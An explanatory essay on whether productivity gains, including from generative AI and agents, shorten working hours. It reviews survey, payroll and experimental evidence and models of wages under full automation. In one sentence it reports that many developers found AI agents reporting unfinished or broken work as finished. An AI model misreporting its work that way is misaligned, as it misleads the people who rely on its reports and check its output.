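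The sizes of the links also show that the causes are hard to separate. In NBER's summary of the research, each extra 1% of GDP in social spending goes with 2–3% fewer hours. Moving every worker from an informal to a formal job goes with almost 50% fewer, and the strictest workplace rules go with about 20% fewer. If these were separate effects, a poor country that raised social spending by 20% of GDP, moved every worker into a formal job and adopted the strictest rules would cut its hours by about three-quarters. Yet total hours at prime working age hardly differ between rich and poor countries, so either the three links overlap heavily or something else, such as women's rising employment, offsets them.

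A comparison of rich and poor countries gives a different answer. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues, 2019) models hours as depending on productivity, taxes and transfers, and attributes about 71% of the link between income and hours to the income effect. A more detailed version of the model gives about 80%. The income effect accounts for most of the link because productivity is more than 16 times as high in the richest third of countries as in the poorest third, while taxes take only about twice as large a share of GDP.

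This doesn't refute the union or tax explanations of the gap in working hours between America and Europe, because those places are about equally rich. Bick and colleagues accept that taxes and transfers may be the main cause of differences among rich countries. Their model has no working-time rules, and they set the strength of the income effect so that the model matches average hours. If regulation tightens as countries grow richer, its effect will appear in the model as part of the income effect. Better evidence would come from reforms that change only one rule or tax.

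### Whether typical workers had a gain to spend

People can't trade higher pay for time off if their pay doesn't rise. Friedman argues that this is the main reason the American week stopped shrinking. Full-time workers averaged 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930. The average week was just under 39 hours in 1970 and still 38.5 in 2012. After inflation, median family income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012.

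The break is even sharper in hourly wages. In 2013 dollars, the average for private-sector workers outside farming who did not supervise others rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. Family income still grew a little, partly because more families had two earners.

Friedman's explanation fits the size of the change quite well. If people take about 15% of their income growth as time off, growth of 2.8% a year shortens a 40-hour week by about 10 minutes each year. Growth of 0.3% shortens it by about one minute a year, which would be easy to miss in four decades of data. Friedman also considers whether people became willing to work longer because office jobs are more pleasant than farm and factory work, but that shift was under way long before the 1970s. To explain why the decline stopped completely, he adds habit, comparison with others and the disadvantage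 of staying outside networks. Telephones, for example, were a luxury when few people had them, but someone without one today is cut off from most other people.

Economists disagree about how far pay has fallen behind productivity, and much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Executives' pay has risen fastest, which raises average pay but barely affects the median. Wages leave out employer-paid health insurance and pensions, which have become a larger part of total pay. Economists also usually adjust wages for inflation using the prices consumers pay, but adjust productivity using the prices of everything the economy produces, including machinery. If computers for business become cheaper and rents rise, pay will seem to fall behind even when workers receive the same share of income.

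The best measure for studying the choice between goods and time is what the typical worker can buy with an hour's pay, so median pay adjusted for consumer prices is the right starting point. Health insurance should count too, since workers value it, but firms pay for it per employee, which gives them a reason to prefer fewer people working longer weeks. The results also depend on the period measured. Median income grew more than twice as fast in the household figures that Beretta and colleagues used, which run from 1984 to 2019, as it did in Friedman's series. The typical household therefore gained something, but much less than the average suggests.

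Well-paid Americans are a problem for Friedman's argument. Their pay rose fastest, so they could best afford more time off, yet they now tend to work longer hours than people who earn less. Slow pay growth can't explain this, but competition for promotions and jobs that reward long hours may. It also isn't certain that American hours stopped falling, since Boppart and Krusell's figures show hours per worker outside farming still declining slowly after 1970. Weaker unions may have contributed to both slow pay growth and the lack of new holidays, in which case the pay slowdown would be only partly responsible.

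The argument matters for AI even if it explains only part of the past. If AI doubled productivity but typical pay rose by only 20%, a 40-hour week would shrink by about one hour at the historical rate, instead of the roughly four hours it would shrink if pay doubled too.

### Preferences and institutions

Limits set by employers don't explain why the fifteen-hour week never arrived. Full-time employees in Germany wanted to work an average of 37.5 hours a week in 2019, and that average has shown no clear trend since 1985. If employees had increasingly wanted more leisure and firms had prevented it, the hours they wanted should have fallen well below the hours they worked, but the gap has widened only slightly.

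But these surveys measure the hours people want if everyone else's stay the same. Ana and Ben would each say they want 40 hours, because each would fall behind by cutting back alone, and a survey would count both as satisfied. Their preference for 30 would show up only if they were asked about a shorter week for both. Some evidence suggests that people like having the same time off as others. Alesina and colleagues found that people were slightly happier where the law required more holidays, though they warn that this is far from enough to recommend a policy.

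Past hours are therefore fairly good evidence that most people, given the pay and customs around them, preferred more income to a very short week, but much weaker evidence about whether a rich country settles at 35 hours or 40. Even if institutions explain only half of the 14% gap in hours between Europe and the United States, they have reduced European hours by about 7%. At the rate hours have historically fallen as productivity rose, productivity would have to rise by about 60% to reduce hours that much.

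## What generative AI has done to working time so far

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has saved its users a few percent of their working time on average. There is little sign that it has shortened their working week, and some may now work longer days. Most of the evidence comes from the first three years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The studies measure time saved on tasks, recorded hours, leisure at work and leisure at home, which people often confuse with one another.

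If AI saves a salaried employee two hours of work in a 40-hour week, the result on each measure depends on how she uses that time.

| What she does with the two hours | Time saved on tasks | Recorded hours | On-the-job leisure | Leisure at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes on other work | 2 hours | No change | No change | No change |
| Takes longer breaks at the office | 2 hours | No change | Up 2 hours | No change |
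| Stops doing unpaid work in the evening | 2 hours | No change | No change | Up 2 hours |
| Moves to a 38-hour contract | 2 hours | Down 2 hours | No change | Up 2 hours |

A survey that asks how much time AI saves gets the same answer in all four cases, while payroll records change only if she moves to a shorter contract. Large time savings and unchanged hours can therefore both be true. (The last column assumes that she doesn't fill her free evenings with housework.)

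### Time saved on tasks

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports their finding that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, that is a rise from 38 to 53 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI.

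| United States | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours saved per user (rough calculation) | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The last row divides the hours saved by the share of users, assuming that users work about as long as everyone else. Each user saved a little over two hours a week at both dates, so almost all of the growth came from new users. That is surprising, given how much the technology improved in less than two years. Recent adopters may have less use for AI than early ones, which would hide growing savings among the early users. Adoption also has plenty of room to grow. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that within most occupations fewer than half of workers use it.

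All these figures are workers' own estimates. The workers had to guess how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and many may have guessed badly.

The time savings are also spread very unevenly across workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,275 American workers from the summer of 2026. More than half did not use AI regularly, but 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. The respondents came from online panels rather than a random sample, so the exact shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, AI is saving the most time for the kind of well-paid professionals who already tend to work the longest weeks.

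When people report how much time AI saves them, it is often unclear whether they have subtracted the extra work it creates. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which users reported saving about 11 hours a week but spending more than six hours checking the output, fixing mistakes and trying again. If the 11 hours don't already account for that extra work, the net saving is less than five hours.

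AI use also creates work for other people. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. A manager who uses AI to produce a long report in ten minutes may save herself an hour but take up an extra quarter of an hour for each of six readers. Her own estimate of the time saved would not include the readers' time.

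### Paid hours in Denmark

Danish records allow a much better test of whether people work shorter paid weeks. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to monthly tax-authority records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They then compared the change in chatbot users' hours since ChatGPT's release with the change for similar non-users.

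They found no effect on hours or earnings, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change how many people they employed either.

This rules out a large shift towards shorter paid weeks but not a small one. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work hours. If they had taken all of that time as shorter paid weeks, the drop should have appeared in the records. But if they had taken only 15% of it that way, the historical share, their hours would have fallen by about 0.4%, or ten minutes in a 40-hour week, which is far too small a change for the study to detect.

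Even ten minutes may be too much to expect. The earlier version of the Danish study estimated that only 3–7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay. At the historical rate, such a small raise would shorten a 40-hour week by less than a minute. The Danish results are therefore what we should expect if people still respond to higher pay as they did in the past, but we would see the same results if people no longer worked less when their pay rose.

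About 85% of users said they moved the saved time to other tasks in their jobs. Fewer than 10% took time off, according to Futurism, a technology news site. AI also created some of the work that filled the saved time. In workplaces that actively supported chatbots, around 17% of users said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. About a third of the new tasks involved checking AI's output or ensuring that its use followed the rules, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the research. Teachers, for instance, had to check whether a chatbot had written students' homework.

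Payroll records contain only the hours that employers report, so they probably miss the time a salaried lawyer spends answering emails in the evening. Comparing AI users with non-users would also miss any change in hours that affected both groups equally.

### Email and evening work

Danish workers chose whether to use a chatbot, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by assigning Copilot, a Microsoft tool that adds AI to email, documents and video meetings, at random. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half received Copilot, and the researchers used activity logs to follow everyone for six months.

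Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours per week on email. Many rarely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who used it in more than half of the weeks. These regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours per week on email, or 31% less. A later version of the paper, which defines users more broadly, estimates a saving of about two hours. Users answered about as many emails as before, so they seem to have done the same work faster.

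Some of the saved time came from evenings and weekends. Before the experiment, the average worker spent 2.2 hours a week on email outside regular hours. Access to Copilot cut this by 18 minutes, and regular use cut it by about 50. This is the best evidence that AI has given anyone more free time, although the workers may have spent that time on other work.

Most of the saved time fell within working hours, and it isn't clear how workers used it. Time in meetings did not change, and workers did not complete noticeably more documents. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", defined as any block of at least 30 minutes during the workday without email, but they could have spent those blocks on either work or leisure. The logs cover Microsoft's own programs, not total working hours, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

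### Signs of longer hours

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *AI and the Extended Workday* that AI has lengthened the working day. They used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, covering about 124,000 people outside the technology industry. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, the working week in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to one at the 25th percentile. Over the whole two decades, the gap associated with exposure to AI in general was 2.25 hours a week, or about half that when the researchers looked only at changes within occupations.

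Jiang and colleagues suggest several reasons. Hourly pay also rose with exposure, so the substitution effect may have encouraged people to work more. AI can also make employees easier to monitor. When many jobs moved home in 2020, hours rose more in those where AI monitoring was most applicable.

The increase was also larger where workers had little bargaining power because a few employers dominated local hiring, and where firms faced strong competition for customers. In both cases, workers keep less of the gain from higher productivity because more of it goes to employers or, through lower prices, to customers. This makes the income effect weaker.

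It is hard to attribute all 3.75 hours to chatbots. Even in late 2024, AI assisted in only 4.1% of American work hours, or about 1.6 hours of a 40-hour week. Workers in highly exposed jobs used it more, but it would be strange if AI had already added more than twice as many hours as the average worker spent using it. The study also classifies people by job rather than by AI use, and its data end 13 months after ChatGPT's release. Highly exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and office work was still changing for other reasons in 2023 as employers called people back from home.

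AI could plausibly lengthen the working day, though. In an interview with Laura Counts of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, the doctoral student Xingqi Maggie Ye described a study she conducted with Aruna Ranganathan, based on eight months of observation at an American technology company with 200 employees and more than 40 interviews. Employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, often without being asked to. Many found this exciting at first but later felt busier and less able to switch off. The study shows how AI can lengthen the working day but not how common this is, because it covers one company in an industry full of enthusiasts and has no comparison group or count of hours.

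Companies that monitor office computers have much larger samples but weaker comparisons. One such company, ActivTrak, found that AI users' workdays were up to 90 minutes longer, according to *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026). *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that ActivTrak measured the span of the workday, not the hours worked. Someone who stops at three to collect her children and answers two emails at nine in the evening has a long span but may have worked few hours.

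People who work long hours may also be more likely to start using AI. In the Korean survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, workers whose weeks were ten hours longer were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar workers. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore count some of the long hours that users already worked as an effect of AI.

Across all 163,638 employees covered by ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), however, the average workday became 2% shorter. Fortune (2026) reported from the same research that time spent emailing had doubled and that the average stretch of focused work had become 9% shorter. In the randomised experiment, by contrast, Copilot reduced time spent on email. The experiment is better evidence of the tool's effect on an individual, but it could not show what happens once everybody's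 colleagues can produce emails in seconds.

### Slack during paid hours

The best data on slack come from the same Korean survey, which the Bank of Korea conducted with 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Workers estimated how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took, rather than giving one overall guess. Those who had used AI in the past week reported a 3.8% fall in working time, equivalent to 1.4% across all workers. About half of users reported almost no change. For a typical user, a single task accounted for about 70% of the saving, so AI seems to have sped up mainly one part of the job.

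The survey also asked people to rate their current output, with their output before using AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. The researchers conclude that workers mainly took the gain as on-the-job leisure. This is possible, since an employee who finishes a fixed amount of work early may prefer not to tell anyone.

But a correlation near zero doesn't show this by itself. The correlation would also be zero if everyone's output had risen by 10%, whether they saved five minutes or five hours. Random errors in people's estimates would also push it towards zero. 36% of users said their output had fallen, which suggests that many found the question difficult or were still learning to use the tools. If people stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8% cut in active work should have raised slack by about three percentage points of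 their time at work. The reported rise was only 1.3 points, so more than half of the time saved probably didn't become slack.

Users who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even if their output had not changed, but the link was weak. The average time saving of 3.8% was associated with job satisfaction only about 0.15 points higher on a scale from −5 to 5.

Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* describes a survey by the videoconferencing company Zoom in which workers used AI to save about 30 minutes a day, some of which they spent on errands and exercise. That is about five times the extra slack in Korea. Zoom sells AI tools for the office and has an interest in such findings, but the larger figure may also reflect the better tools of 2026. On-the-job leisure is the hardest of the four measures to observe, because employees have reason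 to hide it from their employers.

### Leisure at home

AI can also save time on unpaid tasks, such as comparing insurance policies or helping a child with homework. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) studied the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households on their home computers from 2021 to 2024. It sorted websites into leisure sites and sites for productive tasks, such as education and job search. Households that started using ChatGPT spent far more time on leisure sites, while their total time on productive tasks, including ChatGPT, did not change.

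People who start using ChatGPT may be changing their habits for other reasons, so Blank and colleagues compared households by their browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, rather than just by whether they used it. They calculated the share of each household's browsing time spent on sites for tasks a chatbot could do. Households with a higher share were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers attributed the later difference in leisure browsing between households with higher and lower shares to this difference in adoption.

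Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about four and a half, but their method can produce an effect this large from small differences between households. A typical difference in exposure raised adoption by only 2.5 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies any difference in leisure browsing between more and less exposed households by about 40. A gap of roughly 4% is enough to produce the estimate, and something other than ChatGPT could have caused it. For example, households that did a lot of schoolwork online in 2021, during the pandemic, might have moved to entertainment anyway once schools returned to normal. Blank and colleagues control for the general mix of each household's browsing, which should remove some of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

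The source of the extra leisure time is also unclear. If productive browsing took as long as before, the extra time must have come from something the data don't cover, such as phones, television, sleep, chores or paid work. Blank and colleagues argue that people who spend more time online normally do more of everything there, so the lack of growth in productive browsing suggests that people had become much faster at it. In their model, efficiency at these tasks rose by 76–176%. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a family that moved its film watching from the television to a laptop would produce the same pattern.

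Jiang and colleagues found that workers in exposed jobs had less leisure overall. They lost it mainly from socialising, relaxing and travel, so a larger share of what remained was on screens. Their results and the browsing data could both be right, because leisure time on screens can rise while total leisure falls.

### Why the studies disagree

Most jobs have set hours, which explains much of the disagreement. An employee who saves two hours a week usually can't cut her contracted hours, but she can do other work for her employer, slow down, or stop working in the evening. The Danish, Korean and Copilot studies each found signs of one of these responses.

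What people do with saved time may also depend on how many of their colleagues use AI. In the Copilot experiment, the typical worker had only one close colleague with access, so managers had no reason to expect more from the whole team. At the company Ye observed, everyone had access, and extra effort gradually became the norm. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 66% of workers said their employer now expected more from them where almost everyone at their workplace used AI, compared with 25% where only a few people used it.

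If this explanation is right, the free time that early users enjoyed was partly temporary. An employee with a secret shortcut can finish early, but once everyone has the same shortcut, the faster pace becomes the expected one. The evidence is only suggestive, because demanding employers may also be the ones that push hardest for AI. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference between teams with more and fewer Copilot licences, but even in the half with more licences, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had one on average. In Denmark, paid hours did not rise even where employers encouraged chatbots, so higher expectations may have made the working day more intense, or extended it into unpaid evenings, without changing contracted hours.

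### From chatbots to agents

Most of these results concern chatbots, which answer one request at a time while the user waits. By 2026 many people, especially programmers, were using agents, AI systems that carry out a long task on their own. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. With a chatbot, the user might spend 40 minutes on it. With an agent, she might spend 10 minutes giving instructions and 15 minutes checking the result, and do something else during the two hours the agent runs. The possible saving is much larger, and how long she works depends little on how long the agent runs.

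*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the median employee at OpenAI had Codex, the company's programming agent, running for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day by running several agents at once.

The best evidence on agents and working time comes from another software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, packages of code changes that developers submit for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The paper attributes a rise of about 46% to the developers' own use of AI.

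The developers' working time did not fall. Their active days per month rose from 14.1 to 15.2, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. At the historical rate, a doubling of productivity would have cut working time by about 10%, but active days rose by 8%. The true increase was probably smaller, because someone who submits more code leaves a record on more days even if she works the same hours. Extra days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output. The evidence also comes from only one company, chosen because it was so keen on AI, and the count of pull requests doesn't show how much the new code was worth. But the case does show an employer claiming the gain in advance, by giving engineers a target for output and none for time off.

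Checking the agents' work could have lengthened the week much more. The company's developers submitted about three times as many pull requests in total, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment. If people had carefully reviewed everything, agents might have saved much less time.

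In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload. But 41% often found missing or broken parts in work that an agent had reported as finished, and many said that supervising agents was demanding.

Surveys of time saved are also harder to interpret with agents, because people use them for work they would otherwise have skipped. Technical workers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code* typically reported saving about nine hours a week, far more than the average chatbot user. But when 44 of them described work they had done in the past month only because they had an agent, just one said it would have happened anyway, more slowly. Someone who uses an agent for an afternoon's work on an idea she would never have had time to explore may report an afternoon saved, even though her working week is no shorter.

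Agents could lengthen or shorten working hours. They raise the output of each hour of supervision, which could strengthen the substitution effect. An agent that finishes at seven in the evening also sits idle until morning unless someone gives it a new task, so five minutes of work after dinner is unusually productive. But agents don't need anyone to watch them all day, so people could work far fewer hours if employers were content with a normal week's output.

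Software companies rarely run out of work, because there is nearly always another feature to build. In other kinds of work, the amount to be done is more limited. A payroll department, for example, has a fixed number of payslips to issue. If AI agents doubled what each clerk could do in an hour, the employer would have to find the clerks other work, shorten their weeks or employ fewer of them.

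## What happens to work and income if AI can do most jobs

People could take part of past growth as time off because growth raised their pay. Hourly pay depends on productivity and on the share of output that goes to workers:

hourly pay = labour share × productivity

Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income, provided the same price index adjusts pay and output for inflation. Suppose productivity doubles. If the labour share stays at 60%, hourly pay doubles too, and a 40-hour week shrinks to about 36 hours, assuming hours respond to pay as they have historically. If the share drops to 40%, pay rises by only a third and the week shrinks to about 38 hours. At 30%, pay doesn't rise, and below that workers earn less per hour than before.

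Over long periods, modest changes in the labour share have little effect on pay. Even a fall from two-thirds to a half would cut pay by only a quarter, which is small next to a 24-fold rise in productivity. One reason the share held up is that most machines needed people to operate them. A haulage firm that buys another lorry has to find another driver, and competition for drivers raises their pay. A self-driving lorry competes with drivers rather than adding to the demand for them.

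### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how pay changes as machines take over more work, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another.

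Automation affects pay in two opposite ways. Output grows as machines spread to more tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less valuable. Eventually there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, and some people have to do work that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

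K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal work on any task machines can handle. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to one of their examples, in which there is ten times as much capital as labour. Output and pay both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Hourly pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
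| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Pay rises almost sevenfold and then falls back to its starting level, while output keeps growing. Someone who looked only at the first 83% of the process would conclude that automation is excellent for workers, so past wage growth is weak evidence about what the last stages of automation would do.

The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest in more of it, and the extra machines make tasks only humans can do scarce again. The effect on pay depends on whether automation or investment is faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

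| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Grows slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapses, then recovers from about year 9 |

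In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. With the parameter values used in these scenarios, pay ends up about 64% below its starting level. Machines no longer make workers more productive, so people earn what they would in this economy if they had no machines at all.

Pay collapses in the AGI scenarios because Korinek and Suh assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, based on the brain's limited computing capacity. If there is no maximum, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. With their numbers, pay grows forever if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and it grows fastest at 9%. Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation and pay collapses.

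These thresholds are probably too favorable to workers. They are based on the assumption that a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year once machines can do nearly everything, which lets investment grow very fast. Scarce land or minerals would slow investment. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources receive 10% of income, pay peaks after about 10 years even under business as usual. But AI that automates research could make all work, including human work, more productive, and pay could then grow again after a collapse.

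### Pay set by the cost of computing power

Restrepo studies such an economy in the long run. He assumes that machines can do any work with enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that everyone in a competitive market earns what they add to output. He doesn't assume that automating everything is worthwhile.

His argument depends on a distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, and he suggests energy, food and science as examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. A fixed number of people can't supply ever more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do every kind of it, perhaps alongside people. Each worker is then worth the cost of the computing power she saves. If a machine can do an accountant's job for $20 an hour,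 no employer will pay her more than that. If the job later takes half the computing power, the limit falls towards $10.

People in supplementary work are no better protected. They might keep a job, but only if they do it for less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost. Their pay therefore stops growing while output keeps growing, and the labour share of income tends towards zero.

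This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together manage about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, computing capacity would have to grow 8 million to 800 million-fold before the brains of 8 billion people made up only 1% of the total. The share would fall much sooner if machines needed less computing power than brains, as they already do for arithmetic.

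Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his starting economy contains no machines, so his argument guarantees workers only what they could produce by labour alone. Pay collapses to exactly that level in Korinek and Suh's model, so the two results don't conflict. Today's workers also use land, buildings and equipment, and a zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, although he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. The models therefore don't show whether typical pay would rise or fall, but in both, full automation ends the link between pay and output.

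The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the scarce resource, machines take over each occupation gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing power is plentiful but a better algorithm is still needed, pay in an occupation drops suddenly once machines can do the last of its tasks.

### The same output with different owners

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household works fixed hours and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. To see what people might do with the gains, we need to let households choose their hours and own different amounts of capital.

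Suppose 100 households each earn 100 from a 40-hour week. AI then lets machines produce 950 per household, while pay for a 40-hour week falls to 50. The machines' owners reinvest 56% of what the machines earn, the share of output that Korinek and Suh's parameters imply. Everyone chooses their hours using the same logarithmic preferences as the worker in the first model. The table compares equal ownership with an economy in which five households own all the machines and the other 95 own none.

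| Typical household | Weekly hours | Income | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal ownership | 5 | 956 | 424 |
| Five owners, household has a job | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Five owners, household has a job and needs 75 to live | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Five owners, household has no job | 0 | 0 | Only benefits or savings |

Total output rises almost tenfold in either economy. With equal ownership, the typical household consumes more than four times as much as before and works about five hours a week. With five owners, the typical household works as long as before but consumes half as much, while each owner receives 19,000 from the machines.

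The five-hour week depends on a strong income effect. If the burden of work is steeper, as fits the Swedish lottery results, households with equal shares would still work about 31 hours a week. Either figure could be far off, because the lottery and cash-payment studies covered much smaller gains. The consumption gap between owners and non-owners depends much less on these assumptions.

The table also shows three different reasons for a change in hours. Households with equal shares choose to work less because they can afford it. The jobless household has at least as much free time but would rather be earning. The household that needs 75 for rent and food has to work longer because its pay fell, the opposite of what Keynes expected from abundance.

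Average hours would hide these differences. If 45 of the 95 households without capital lost their jobs and the other 50 worked 60 hours, the average over all 100 households would fall from 40 hours to about 30. This would look like a large move towards leisure, although only the five owners had chosen to work less.

In both models, everyone who wants a job finds one, because pay falls until employers want to hire them. But real labour markets have minimum wages, and people need to earn enough to cover travel and child care. If the value of their work fell below either the minimum wage or these costs, many would have no job.

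How close a real economy would come to either case depends on who owns the capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* finds that inequality would rise at first and then fade if production continued to need human thinking. If it didn't, inequality would jump, and the jump would be larger at first because people own AI even more unequally than other capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) concludes that a falling labour share "necessarily" increases inequality, but that is true only while ownership stays as uneven as it is now. In the example, all households are equally rich even though the labour share falls below 1%, because they own equal shares of the capital.

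### Output that most people don't buy

An economy could have enough customers to produce ten times as much even if most households had no money, because every dollar of output is also a dollar of somebody's income. In the example, the five owners receive 95,000 between them, so the economy would produce what they want. Makers of cheap shoes would close or make other things.

The owners could consume more, but they could also buy more machines. This makes investment a third use for higher productivity, besides consumption and time off. In the long run in Korinek and Suh's model, about 20% of output replaces worn-out capital, another 36% adds new capital, and the remaining 44% goes to consumption. An owner who stopped adding capital could immediately consume 80% of output. But an owner who kept investing would be consuming more than that after three to four years, because consumption would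 grow by 18% a year. With returns this high, even owners who care only about consumption have good reason to postpone much of it.

*Redistributive Policies* describes a possible result in which a booming AI economy becomes increasingly self-contained while a human economy stagnates beside it. For instance, AI running in data centres might design power plants that supply more data centres. Measured output would grow very quickly, even if most people had neither more goods nor more leisure by choice.

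The worry about a shortage of customers has some force in the short run. If the owners want to save more than companies want to invest, total spending falls and machines stand idle. Investment also has to serve someone's wants eventually, unless the owners value wealth or power for its own sake. But that someone need not be the typical household, so the need for customers would not guarantee ordinary people a share of the gains.

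AI investment is still a small part of the economy but is growing quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite figures showing that private AI investment in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, or roughly 1% of American output.

### Why employers might still need people

Pay would continue to rise if there were always some essential work that AI did not do. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for example, AI raises pay but lowers the labour share, because output grows faster than pay. This combination occurs only when the ease of replacing workers with AI falls within a certain range. If AI is a perfect substitute for workers, pay falls.

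Remaining bottlenecks might help only some people, though. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers who compete with AI from workers who complement it. The first group can't earn more than it costs to have AI do the same work, so their pay falls as AI improves. Pay for the second group rises faster than GDP. The ratio between the two groups' pay depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many workers are in each group. Retraining would thus help the people who changed groups but not narrow the pay gap for those left behind. Korinek and Suh reach a bleaker result when workers differ in skill, because the group that machines can't replace may keep shrinking.

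Some economists argue that people could specialise in whatever AI was relatively worst at. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Restrepo replies that this specialisation can't last in bottleneck work. As AI's output grew and people's stayed fixed, the economy would need more of that work than people could supply, so computers would have to start doing it too. Comparative advantage ensures that people can earn something, but not necessarily enough to live on.

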